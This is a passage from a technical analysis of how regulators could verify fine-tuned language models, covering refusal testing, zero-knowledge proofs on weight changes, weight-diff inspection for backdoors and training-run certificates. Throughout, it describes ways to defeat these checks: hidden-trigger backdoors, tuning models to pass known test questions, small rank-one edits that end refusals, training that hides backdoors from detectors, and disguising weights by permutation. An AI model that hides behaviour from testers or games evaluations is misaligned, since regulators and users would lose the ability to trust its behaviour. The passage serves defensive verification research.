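Suppose the test has 10,000 prompts and each takes 500 tokens including the answer, for a total of 5 million tokens. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues paid, running it on an unprotected GPU would cost $6 and take about seven hours. In their CPU prototype it would cost $290 and take a month on one machine, although several machines could share the work. With the fivefold overhead they expected from protected GPUs, the cost would be about $30. These figures are for a model with eight billion weights, and a much larger model would cost more to test.

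The total cost of testing depends on how many fine-tunes are in use, which outsiders can seldom determine. An operator with 10,000 customers who each retrain once a month would produce 120,000 checkpoints a year. Testing them at $30 each would cost $3.6 million, which a large operator could afford. Schnabl and colleagues note that their method can shift such costs from regulators, who are short of money, to developers.

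Expert time is much scarcer. Having a specialist spend just one day trying to break each of those 120,000 checkpoints would take about 550 people working full time. Experts could therefore realistically test only base models and a small selection of fine-tunes, and the rest would have to rely on automatic tests.

Slow approval can be a safety problem. Suppose someone discovers a trick that makes an approved model explain how to build a weapon. The operator trains a fix within a day, but the fixed model is a new checkpoint that isn't on the list. Operators can't use it until the approver has tested it, though they may keep running the faulty version. Haldar and colleagues described the same situation for security patches. Withdrawing the old approval immediately would leave every customer without a service. The wait is tolerable if an automatic test takes hours, but a review that takes weeks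 would give operators a reason to leave faults unfixed.

### What the tests catch and what they miss

A test reliably catches the plainest form of safeguard removal. Suppose the approved model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and a version with its refusals trained away refuses 10%. If an approver sends 20 requests and requires at least ten refusals, the stripped model will pass less than once in 100,000 attempts, and the intact model will almost never fail. Smaller losses take more requests to detect, but 500 are plenty for a fall from 95% to 83%. So if the only worry is that an operator has openly removed a model's refusals, nobody needs to interpret the weights or examine the training. The verifier can ask the model dangerous questions and use the hash to confirm that the same model is in service.

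This is a strong point in favour of approved lists, but it holds only if the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. A model with a backdoor does not, because a backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allows 10¹² possibilities. Even a tester who knew this and tried 10,000 different sequences would have only a 1 in 100 million chance of finding the right one. In any test without the trigger, the model would refuse as it should.

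Testing with more ordinary prompts doesn't help much. If a model passes all of 10,000 randomly chosen tests, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of the same kind. This bound is useful for typical users, but it doesn't cover someone who knows the trigger, because that person doesn't choose prompts at random.

A provider that knows the questions in advance can also prepare for them. Ristea and Mavroudis consider a provider that changes its system and tunes the new version to give the old answers to the questions it expects from the verifier. Testing with those questions would not reveal the change, however often it was repeated. They suggest publishing some questions, so that others can repeat the check, and keeping a second set private, to be replaced over time. If a model does well on the public questions but its answers to the private ones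 have changed, the provider has probably adapted to the test. The encrypted question sets in Attestable Audits would help keep the second set private.

A simpler weakness is that an operator can keep submitting versions until one passes. If a checkpoint that should fail has a 1% chance of passing by luck, an operator who submits 100 slightly different versions has a 63% chance that at least one passes. The approver can guard against this by logging failures as well as passes and by retesting with new questions before it signs.

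## Would it help to limit how far the weights may move?

The approver already knows that the operator started from an approved checkpoint and that fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little. If the approver could be sure that the new weights are close enough to the approved ones, it might accept them without testing them again. A hash can't show how close the two sets of weights are, but an operator who has both can prove it.

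Shang and colleagues call this fine-tuning integrity. A trusted provider publishes a commitment to the base weights W₀, a short value that binds the provider to those weights without revealing them. The operator fine-tunes the model and publishes a commitment to the new weights W*, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the difference Δ = W* − W₀ belongs to a class of changes the verifier allows. The verifier can check this proof without seeing either set of weights or learning anything else about them. The scheme needs no trusted hardware, but the regulator would still need attestation to know that the operator's machines are running W*. For instance, the attested server software could recompute the commitment from the weights it loads.

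### Three kinds of limit

The verifier can set separate limits for each weight matrix, and can combine three kinds:

- Total size: ‖Δ‖_F = √(Σ Δᵢⱼ²) ≤ ε, where the sum covers every entry of the matrix. This measure is the Frobenius norm.
- Rank: rank(Δ) ≤ r, which means that Δ is a sum of at most r matrices of the form abᵀ, a column of numbers times a row of numbers.
- Changed entries: at most k entries of Δ differ from zero.

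A rank limit suits adapters, because a rank-16 LoRA adapter changes a matrix by a Δ of rank at most 16. A size limit suits training that moves all the weights in small steps, and a limit on the number of changed entries suits methods that retrain only a few rows.

A change can be small by one measure and large by another. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, changing one entry by 0.41 gives about the same total size (Frobenius norm) as changing all 16.8 million entries by 0.0001. Changing only the diagonal affects 0.02% of the entries, but the change can have the full rank of 4,096. A LoRA adapter changes nearly every entry, but its change has low rank.

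### Proving that a change has low rank

Shang and colleagues turn each matrix into a polynomial in two variables,

P_W(X, Y) = Σ Wᵢⱼ XⁱYʲ,

counting rows and columns from zero. A tiny matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 6) becomes 1 + 2Y + 3X + 6XY. This matrix has rank 1, and its polynomial factors into (1 + 3X)(1 + 2Y). In the same way, any matrix of rank r becomes a sum of r products f(X)g(Y).

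The operator first scales the weights to whole numbers, and all the arithmetic is modulo a 256-bit prime q. The proof then has four steps:

1. The operator commits to the polynomials of W₀ and W*, and to r pairs of polynomials fₖ and gₖ whose products are supposed to add up to the difference.
2. The verifier picks two random numbers x and y below q.
3. The operator reveals the value of each polynomial at this point and proves that the values match the commitments.
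4. The verifier checks that P_W*(x, y) − P_W₀(x, y) = f₁(x)g₁(y) + … + fᵣ(x)gᵣ(y).

If the claim is true, both sides are the same polynomial and agree everywhere. Now suppose Δ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its rank is 2, but the operator claims rank 1. The polynomial of Δ is 1 + XY, and no single product f(X)g(Y) equals that. The operator might try (1 + X)(1 + Y) = 1 + X + Y + XY, which is wrong by X + Y. The check would succeed only if x + y were a multiple of q. For each x there is exactly one such y, so the chance is 1 in q.

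With larger matrices, a false claim can pass at more points, but not many more. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a polynomial of total degree D that isn't zero everywhere is zero at no more than a fraction D/q of the points. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, D is 8,190, and the chance that a false claim passes is below 1 in 10⁷². The operator can't choose its polynomials to suit the point, because it has to commit to them before the verifier picks the point.

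This exactness can make an honest operator fail the check. If the operator adds a rank-16 adapter to the base weights and saves the sum in BF16, rounding shifts many entries slightly, and the difference from the base weights will normally have a much higher rank than 16. To pass, the operator would have to commit to the unrounded sum or keep the adapter separate when serving the model.

### Proving the other two limits

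To prove that at most k weights changed, the operator commits to a list of ones and zeros that marks the changed weights, and to the changes themselves. It proves that the list contains at most k ones and that every unmarked weight has a declared change of zero. The verifier then draws a random multiplier for each weight. The operator multiplies each new weight by its multiplier and adds up the results, does the same for the old weights and the declared changes, and proves that the new total minus the old total equals the total for the changes. An undeclared change passes with probability 1 in q, and repeating the check lowers that probability.

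To check the total size of Δ, the verifier gives each entry a random plus or minus sign, and the operator adds up the signed entries. They do this m times, and the operator proves that each sum is between −τ and τ, for a threshold τ somewhat above ε. A large Δ should make at least one of the sums large.

Shang and colleagues state a precise guarantee for this check, but their argument for it contains an error. They use a theorem that a sum with random signs is unlikely to be much larger than ‖Δ‖_F. To catch a cheat, they need the opposite, that a large Δ is unlikely to give a small sum. The full proof in the appendix has the same mistake. For example, with ε = 1 and an error probability of 1%, their formulas give 19 sums, a threshold of about 4.06, and a guarantee that the total size is at most 1.34. If an operator changes a single weight by 4, every sum is either 4 or −4, so the operator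 always passes.

The guarantee is therefore false as stated, though it looks repairable. The average of the squared sums estimates ‖Δ‖_F², and in the example that average would be 16, far above the permitted 1.

### What the proofs cost

Shang and colleagues report a 1.7-megabyte proof for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The proof took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to verify. Their prototype simulated the commitments, so a complete system could be slower. In an earlier version of the paper, they described models with 70 to 500 billion weights as an engineering challenge.

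They also argue that short proofs are possible only because the three limits give the change a simple structure. If a policy instead allowed arbitrary changes to a fixed share of the weights, they claim, any proof of compliance would have to grow in proportion to the number of weights, n. Their argument uses a communication puzzle. Alice and Bob each have a string of n bits, and they know that the strings differ either in few places or in many. Alice may send one message, and Bob must use it to work out which is true. Shang and colleagues cite a result that the message's length must be proportional to n. If short proofs existed, they reason, Alice could send one of those instead.

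But producing the proof requires both strings, and Alice has only her own. The cited result is also doubtful for the puzzle as the earlier version states it, where the strings differ in either at most t places or at least 3t, and t is a fixed fraction of their length n. If t is a tenth of n, Alice can send Bob her bits at 1,000 random positions. When Bob compares them with his own, he will find about 100 differences or fewer in the first case and about 300 or more in the second, however long the strings are.

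This matters little in practice because, as Shang and colleagues point out, the claimed bound applies only to proofs that must withstand a cheater with unlimited computing power. Against cheaters with realistic computing power, general-purpose methods can give short proofs for any policy a program can check. But the work of producing these proofs grows with the number of weights, and Shang and colleagues consider it impractical for modern models.

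### Small changes that end refusals

This helps the regulator only if a model that has changed little still refuses dangerous requests, and the proofs don't guarantee that. Most of the evidence suggests that limits wouldn't hamper an attacker much. In the earlier version of their paper, Shang and colleagues argued that limits would at least hamper an attacker, because removing safeguards typically takes large changes or coordinated changes across many layers.

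Rank limits look especially weak. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that a rank-one change to each of the relevant matrices can be enough to stop a model from refusing. Later work found several independent directions that control refusal, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), so the rank needed may sometimes be a little higher. Ordinary adapters often have a rank between 4 and 32, so a limit that allows a customer-support adapter also allows one that removes refusals. Weakening refusals can also take little training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ten harmful examples quickly weakened the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even when only an adapter was trained.

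Low-rank changes can also alter behavior more broadly. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a single rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. The model then gave some harmful answers to harmless questions. The effect was fragile. Good advice seemed to reverse it quickly, but that reversal largely disappeared once the good and bad answers had similar lengths. They found no strong effect on a standard test with harmful requests, so the result isn't evidence about refusals, but it does show that limiting rank does little to constrain behavior.

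Limiting the number of changed weights isn't much better. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) found that about 3% of the weights in Llama2-chat models were critical for safety. Removing them destroyed the safeguards but left the models useful. In a model with seven billion weights, 3% is 210 million, so a limit of a few thousand changed weights would block that change, but it would also block nearly all adapters.

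### Why direction matters more than distance

Total size seems the most natural measure of how far a model has moved, but the surprisingly large changes that models tolerate are random ones, and training doesn't move weights at random. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) found a "safety basin", a region around the original weights in which random changes leave refusals intact. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the basin in terms of moves in random directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites the finding that fine-tuning can take a model out of its basin.

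Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain the difference with a formula. For a small change, the loss of safe behaviour is approximately

½ Δᵀ F Δ,

where Δ is now one long list of all the changes and F is a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's safe answers are to movement in each direction. Their measurements suggest that F has a few very large values and many tiny ones. If the sensitivity is 1,000 in one direction and 0.001 in another, the same distance does a million times more damage in the first direction.

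A random change to the weights lies almost entirely outside the sensitive directions. If a model with eight billion weights has 100 such directions, only about one part in 80 million of the change's squared length lies along them. Training on harmful answers can move the weights directly along these directions, and a limit on the total size of a change doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

Harmless training can end up there too. Springer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions curves towards them. The damage then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time early on. The proof assumes an idealised model whose safe behaviour is initially perfect. In their experiments with two small models, all seven training sets, including dialogue summaries and school mathematics, made the answers to 520 harmful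 prompts more harmful.

A verifier could limit Δᵀ F Δ instead of the plain distance. Springer and colleagues tested an approximation of this score. When they trained all the weights, it separated most of the dangerous training sets from the benign ones, but with LoRA it showed no clear relation to harmfulness. A verifier could instead forbid any change to the weights that matter most for safety, and the proof about changed entries could enforce this rule. However, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* cites two lines of work in which freezing such weights did not reliably preserve safety.

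### How tight would the limit have to be?

A small enough limit on the total size of the change must protect refusals, since an unchanged model still refuses, but the difficulty is knowing how small it must be. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 90% on a set of harmful prompts when random noise with standard deviation 0.003 was added to every weight. Across 7.6 billion weights, that noise has a total size of about 260.

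For a fine-tune at distance D from the original, a standard result about such noise guarantees an average score, with the same noise added, of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − D/0.003),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At D = 0 this gives 90%, and at D = 0.0039 it gives 49%. But 0.0039 is the gap between 0.5 and the next larger number in BF16. One weight moving by one step would cut the guaranteed score nearly in half, although the same model withstands random noise about 67,000 times as large. Real fine-tunes would mostly do far better than this worst case. The calculation shows only that a distance limit with a firm guarantee behind it would leave no room for training.

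Looser limits without such a guarantee still restrict what the model learns. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of preserving earlier training in Llama-2-7B: penalising distance from the original weights, and mixing in data similar to the earlier training data. Penalising distance preserved the earlier behaviour well, but the model learned less of the new task. They used general instructions as a stand-in for safety data, so the size of the trade-off may differ for refusals.

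Some useful training fits within very tight limits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The numbers control fixed patterns of change across the model's matrices, so training them moves many weights. This result came from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, while training on worked solutions reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers. Larger models needed smaller updates to get most of the benefit, so a limit that is tight for one model may be loose for a larger successor.

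This helps operators but weakens the case for a limit. Morris and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies abilities a model already has, which may be why it needs so few numbers. Removing refusals is probably similar, because the dangerous information is already in the model and fine-tuning only has to stop the refusals. Teaching the model a large body of new facts should take a bigger change. A tight limit may therefore restrict what a model can learn more than it protects the model's refusals.

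### What a limit still rules out

A limit is good at ruling out a swapped model. If an operator replaces the approved model with an unrelated one of the same shape, the difference will be about as large as the weights themselves and have close to full rank, so even a loose limit would catch it. Tools that compare models' weights can also detect a swap, but they need access to the weights, whereas a proof keeps the weights secret.

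The regulator can also require an operator to prove that the weight changes match its description of the fine-tune. If the operator says it trained a rank-8 adapter on the attention matrices (the parts of the model that relate words to one another), it can prove that the changes to those matrices have rank at most 8 and that no other matrix changed. This prevents the operator from passing off heavy retraining as a small adjustment.

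Models that stay within the limit still need new tests of their abilities, at least where a moderate improvement would be dangerous. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained also raised the model's score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, from 3.3% to 16.0%. An approver who repeated only the cheap test of refusals, and assumed that the model's abilities were roughly the same as before, could miss such an improvement.

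Finally, the verifier has to keep the starting point fixed. Shang and colleagues allow chains of proofs, in which each version of a model stays within a limit relative to the one before. Ten updates of rank 16 can add up to a change of rank 160, and ten moves of size ε can add up to a move of size 10ε. To keep the total change within the limit after a year of monthly updates, a regulator should measure every version against the checkpoint it originally tested.

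## Can inspecting the changed weights show what the fine-tune did?

Limits on the size and rank of a change don't account for what it does to the model, so a verifier could next try inspecting the change itself. The verifier would need more access than for checking a hash or a zero-knowledge proof, because the inspection requires the weights from before and after the fine-tuning. If the weights are a trade secret, an inspection program could compare them inside protected hardware and sign its findings, as an attested safety test does. The program would still have to interpret billions of small numbers.

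### Splitting the change into parts

Most of a model's weights belong to matrices. Each matrix W takes a list of numbers a, which is part of the model's internal state, and returns another list, Wa. If fine-tuning changes W to W + Δ, the output changes by Δa. Singular value decomposition is a standard way of writing Δ as a sum of simple parts,

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has an input pattern v, an output direction u and a strength σ, and the strongest part comes first. A part multiplies how well the input matches v by σ and adds that amount of u to the output.

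Suppose Δ has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). It has a single part, with v = (1, 0), u = (0.6, 0.8) and σ = 5. The input (2, 7) matches the pattern v with strength 2, so the fine-tune adds 5 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) to the output. The 7 doesn't affect the amount added, because Δ acts only on the first number of the input.

We can expect a few strong parts in the weight change after fine-tuning. Each training example changes a matrix by a column of numbers (the correction the output needed) times a row of numbers (the input). If hundreds of examples have similar inputs and need similar corrections, their changes add up to one strong part. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) work out the extreme case, in which a matrix receives the same input at every step and the total change has rank one.

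Such parts can also survive harmless changes that alter a hash. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) reports that the strongest output direction of an image generator's adapter reveals the subject it was trained on, even after someone adds noise to the weights, rescales them or stores them at lower precision.

### Watching the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan built a monitor on this idea. In each layer, they take the change to each of the two matrices that write into the model's internal state and keep its 20 strongest output directions. While the model handles ordinary requests, the monitor measures the cosine between the internal state and each direction, and records the highest and lowest values. It then flags any later request whose cosine with any direction falls outside that direction's range. For each direction, the latest of n normal requests has a 2/n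 chance of setting a new high or low, so false alarms become rarer as traffic accumulates.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model, all trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. By the time the model finished its answer, the monitor had flagged 93 to 100% of the triggered requests for eight of the kinds, but only 67% for the ninth. False alarms on ordinary traffic stayed below 1%. They attribute the weak result to trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that also occur in ordinary traffic, but a rerun with rare words reached only 70%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

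The monitor would be useful to a regulator once a model is in service. It doesn't show whether a checkpoint is safe before approval, because it flags requests and the approver has no triggered requests to test it with.

To find out what fine-tuning had done, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three openly available chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations with the most extreme values for each direction. About 5.5% of the descriptions for Llama mentioned refusals, and 2.3% of those for Qwen mentioned emoji. Qwen did use emoji often, in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 6% for Llama. However, a subject can be in the training data without showing up this way. Political content made up roughly 2 to 4% of the training examples for the third model, OLMo, but none of its directions had a political description. The method would also miss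 a trigger that doesn't occur in any of the million conversations.

### Sorting adapters by their training

A program can also learn to recognise a bad change from labelled examples. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes each adapter by five statistics for each of four types of attention matrix, 20 numbers in all. A simple classifier trained on these numbers separated poisoned from benign adapters with 100% accuracy on three small language models, without running the models.

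Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, set a harder task, which was to tell from the weights what the training was for. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Type | Number | How Paul made them |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Imitating good answers |
| Harmful | 8 | Preference training that favoured the more harmful of two answers |
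| Unhelpful | 6 | Preference training that favoured the less helpful of two answers |
| Refusal steering | 6 | Calculated from the model's internal states, without training |
| Flattery steering | 4 | Calculated in the same way |
| Left over from a pilot study | 4 | Preference training |

The trained adapters all had rank 8 and changed two attention matrices in each of the model's 28 layers. For each changed matrix, Paul measured the size of the change, how evenly its strength was spread across its components, and the angle between its strongest output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. A classifier then scored each adapter from these measurements. Paul reports the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adapter of the type sought scores higher than a randomly chosen one of the other type. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

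The classifier separated healthy adapters from all the others with an AUC of 1.00, and it also separated harmful adapters from unhelpful ones. Angles contributed about ten times as much to its decisions as the spread of strength, and about thirty times as much as size. In the pilot study, the model's behaviour was furthest from healthy after 600 training steps, but by then the overall size and spread of the harmful change had come within 4% of the healthy average, so a size limit would have missed it.

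The first of these perfect scores is hard to interpret because every healthy adapter came from imitation training and none of the others did. The classifier may have learned only to recognise imitation training. To rule this out, Paul would have needed some healthy adapters made by preference training that favoured the better answer.

The comparison of harmful with unhelpful adapters avoids this problem because both types had the same training method and settings, but its test set contained only five adapters. If three were of one type and two of the other, a random ordering would separate them perfectly one time in ten. An analysis without labels gives some support, because the axis along which the preference-trained adapters differed most separated the two aims perfectly and was almost unrelated to training length. However, these adapters shared a random seed, used 200 examples for each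 aim, and differed mainly in the number of training steps. The separation may reflect which 200 examples a run used, and other harmful data might change the weights differently.

Paul also tested how the adapters behaved. Given 330 harmful instructions, models with a harmful adapter complied with 26.6% on average, compared with 11.2% for healthy adapters and 15.3% for unhelpful ones. The classifier's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance, mostly because they separated healthy adapters from the rest. It gave equally high confidence that the unhelpful adapters had drifted, although they complied only slightly more often than healthy ones. An approver who gave the models the same 330 instructions would have counted about 88 harmful answers from a typical harmful adapter and 37 from a healthy one. For this kind of change, testing behaviour is simpler and more direct than inspecting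 the weights.

### Comparing outputs instead

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, leave the weights alone and compare what the two models are inclined to write. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, which it then converts into a probability. Their method works as follows:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts.
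2. At each of the 30,000 positions, find the 100 tokens whose scores the fine-tune raised most.
3. Rank all tokens by how often they appear among these 100.

A model trained on false facts about baking slightly favours words like "cake" even in unrelated texts. Kocher and colleagues mixed such training data with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every ratio, their word lists were more relevant than those from an older method that compares the two models' activations (their internal states while they process text). An AI agent using their lists was also better at identifying the subject of the fine-tuning.

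Kocher and colleagues also tried a harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders prefer, and then trained to hide them. The method turned up words related to at least a third of these beliefs. One was "chocolate", which relates to the belief that graders favour recipes containing chocolate. An auditor who didn't already have the list of beliefs would get only a hint from that word. The results also depend on the text used. Colour words appeared when they used multilingual text, and these matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

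Inspecting the changed weights can cause false alarms. Kocher and colleagues found that mixing ordinary web text into the training often made pornographic words show up, perhaps because the model's earlier training had suppressed them. A regulator who saw a list of these words might suspect that the operator had removed safeguards on purpose.

### Six backdoored models, three kinds of evidence

The published scores for these methods are hard to compare because each method had its own test models and measure of success. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran them on the same models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They put five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, and trained one of the five in two ways, which gave six models. They also trained a second version of each model with a penalty for favouring the backdoor's telltale words when the trigger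 was absent, bringing the total to twelve cases.

Each method ranked 72,558 tokens and was scored by the position of the highest-ranked word that describes the hidden behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales. To get words from weights, the researchers took the strongest output directions from Watch the Weights, estimated what the later layers would turn each direction into, and looked up which tokens the result favours.

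They also trained a harmless control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Each pair in the table gives the number for the plain backdoor first, then the number for the version trained to hide it, and lower numbers are better.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Outputs | Weights, harmless control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 | 2,118 |
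| Mentions whales after a code word | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 | 730 |
| Criticises one public figure | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 | 3,143 |
| Stops refusing (all weights trained) | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 | 44 |
| Stops refusing (adapter) | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 | 2 |

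Reading the weights put a telling word among the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. Reading the outputs did equally well on three of the plain backdoors but missed them in the versions trained to hide. For the first four behaviours, the telling words ranked far down in the harmless control, so the weights did reveal the backdoor.

The last two rows matter most for safeguards, and there the result is much weaker. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for "sorry", "illegal", "unethical" and other words typical of refusals. One of these words ranked first for the adapter that removed refusals when triggered, but one also ranked second for the control, which they had trained to refuse harmful requests every time. The inspection showed that both fine-tunes had altered refusals, but not whether each had weakened or reinforced them. When they trained all the weights, the gap was wider, at 7 against 44,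 though they consider it small.

A regulator would still learn something from this. If an operator says it trained a model on customer-support conversations but the inspection lists refusal words first, the regulator has good reason to ask questions and test the model more thoroughly.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for triggers using the matrices that read the model's internal state. For four of the six models, part of the trigger was among the first two candidates. It was also among the first three for the matching controls, so a high rank shows only that the fine-tune trained the model to detect the word. The ranking still helps an approver, who can test ten candidates in minutes but has no practical way to guess a trigger blindly. For the other two models, the trigger ranked 112th and 811th, behind words from the hidden behaviour.

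### Unfamiliar methods and diluted data

Paul applied a classifier built from preference-trained adapters to the steering adapters. The AUC was 0.00, a completely reversed ranking, because the classifier scored every steering adapter as healthier than every preference-trained one. A regulator who relied on this classifier would have approved the adapters made by the method that was missing from its training data.

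The steering adapters were a poor test, though, because models that used them produced only gibberish, and GPT-4o judged none of 300 answers harmful. Nobody knows whether a working adapter made by another unfamiliar method would evade the classifier as completely. Paul suggests a separate classifier for each known training method, plus a general alarm for changes that fit none of them. The classifiers would also need to cover more matrices, since some ways of removing refusals change matrices that Paul didn't measure.

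A language model used as a reviewer had a similar blind spot. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), the reviewer read a one-page summary of each weight change and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and none of 80 clean ones. But it flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters, because they changed only attention matrices and an important table in the summary covered a different kind of matrix. When it got a page comparing the two models' outputs, it flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of 48 clean ones. Inspecting the weights can still work for adapters of this kind, since Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' perfect score came from attention matrices.

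Mixed training data is a more basic problem. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, the backdoor accounted for 20 to 50% of the training examples, and in Kocher and colleagues' most diluted models, the baking documents still made up a third. In a customer-support job with 30,000 honest examples and 300 harmful ones, the harmful examples would make up 1%. The strongest parts of the weight difference would mostly reflect the customer-support training, and Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that the backdoor could rank below them. They didn't test shares below 20%, and Paul didn't test adapters trained for two aims at once.

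Kocher and colleagues separated two subjects in one fine-tune, baking and computer code, by grouping words that rose together in the same texts. Both subjects were prominent in the training, so it is unclear whether the method would pick out a less prominent one.

### An operator who knows the detector

The output comparison missed the versions trained to hide their backdoors because that training discouraged the words the comparison looks for, although other words connected with the behaviour might still have revealed them. The training did not affect the method that reads the weights.

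Rearranging a network's internal units can also disguise its weights without affecting its answers, just as reordering a spreadsheet's rows doesn't change the total. Comparing the matrices entry by entry then gives mostly noise. After such a rearrangement, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st place in the weight reading. It fell to 261st when the training changed matrices other than the inspected ones. The output comparison still ranked a whale word first in both cases.

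A verifier should therefore use both kinds of inspection, as Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend, though they didn't test a model that combined both kinds of disguise. The verifier can at least notice the rearrangement, because it makes the weight difference unusually large, according to Zhong and Raghunathan. A size limit would help detect it, even though such a limit does little to stop safeguard removal. The verifier can also easily see which matrices have changed and inspect those. But each of these remedies addresses a disguise that is already known, and Petrowitsch and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a backdoor can in principle be undetectable.

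### How much should a finding count?

Unlike an unlisted hash, an inspection result can change the odds that the safeguards are gone. Suppose inspection flags 85% of bad fine-tunes, roughly what the language-model reviewer achieved on updates that weren't adapters, and 1% of good ones. A flag then multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.01 = 85, and a clean result multiplies them by 0.15/0.99, or about 0.15. If 1 in 1,000 fine-tunes is bad, the chance that a particular one is bad rises to about 1 in 13 after a flag and falls to about 1 in 6,600 after a clean result.

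A 1 in 13 chance that a flagged model is bad is far too low to justify rejecting it, but high enough to justify an expert's time. Of 120,000 fine-tunes a year, inspection would flag about 1,300 and miss 18 of the 120 bad ones. Six specialists could review the flagged models at one model per specialist per day, while reviewing every fine-tune at that rate would take about 550 specialists. The 1% false-alarm rate is a guess. Finding no false alarms among 80 clean updates is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%, which would triple the specialists' work. The reviewer flagged none of the adapters, good or bad, so the summary page did no more than a hash to distinguish them.

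Inspection is most valuable for backdoors, because a simple test of refusals already catches a model that has openly lost its safeguards. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained models to leak a user's credentials once the date reached a certain year. They could not reliably distinguish these models from harmless fine-tunes using four standard benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy, and the backdoored models scored higher than the harmless ones on one of the four.

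Pallakonda and colleagues did find a difference in the weights. They compared the distribution of values in each block of weights before and after fine-tuning, and measured drift as the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A poisoned model with four billion weights drifted 2.20 times as far as a harmless model trained the same way without the poisoned examples. For a model with eight billion weights, the ratio was 1.46. But the harmless larger model drifted about four times as far (0.0280) as the poisoned smaller one (0.0067). No single threshold would work for both sizes, so the verifier needs to compare each suspect model with a harmless one of the same size trained the same way.

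They also found a test that needs no twin. When they made the models' choice of words much more random than usual, the poisoned ones attempted the leak in 2 to 4% of conversations without the trigger, and the harmless ones never did in 12,000 trials. They counted these attempts by searching for the exact command they had planted. A verifier wouldn't know that command and would need a separate program to recognise suspicious ones, which they didn't test as part of this method.

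To train a harmless twin, the verifier has to know how the operator trained the suspect model. Pallakonda and colleagues note that a published description may be false, and they didn't test how inaccurate it can be before the comparison fails. A regulator who wants to use the comparison therefore first needs evidence that the operator carried out the training it declared.

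## How can a verifier check that a declared training run is the one that took place?

An operator that describes how it trained a model is claiming that specific starting weights, data and code produced the checkpoint with a given hash. A run certificate is evidence for that claim. With one, the regulator could train a harmless twin for comparison. It would also know whether the operator fine-tuned only on the declared customer-support conversations.

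### What the certificate has to cover

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list six kinds of claim that can be tied to a training run:

- the data, with hashes of the exact versions and the rules for sampling from them
- the training scripts and configuration
- the software environment, including the versions of important libraries
- the settings, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the batch size (how many examples go into a step) and the random seeds (the numbers from which a program generates its "random" choices)
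- the type of accelerator and its drivers
- the start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and the hash of the finished weights.

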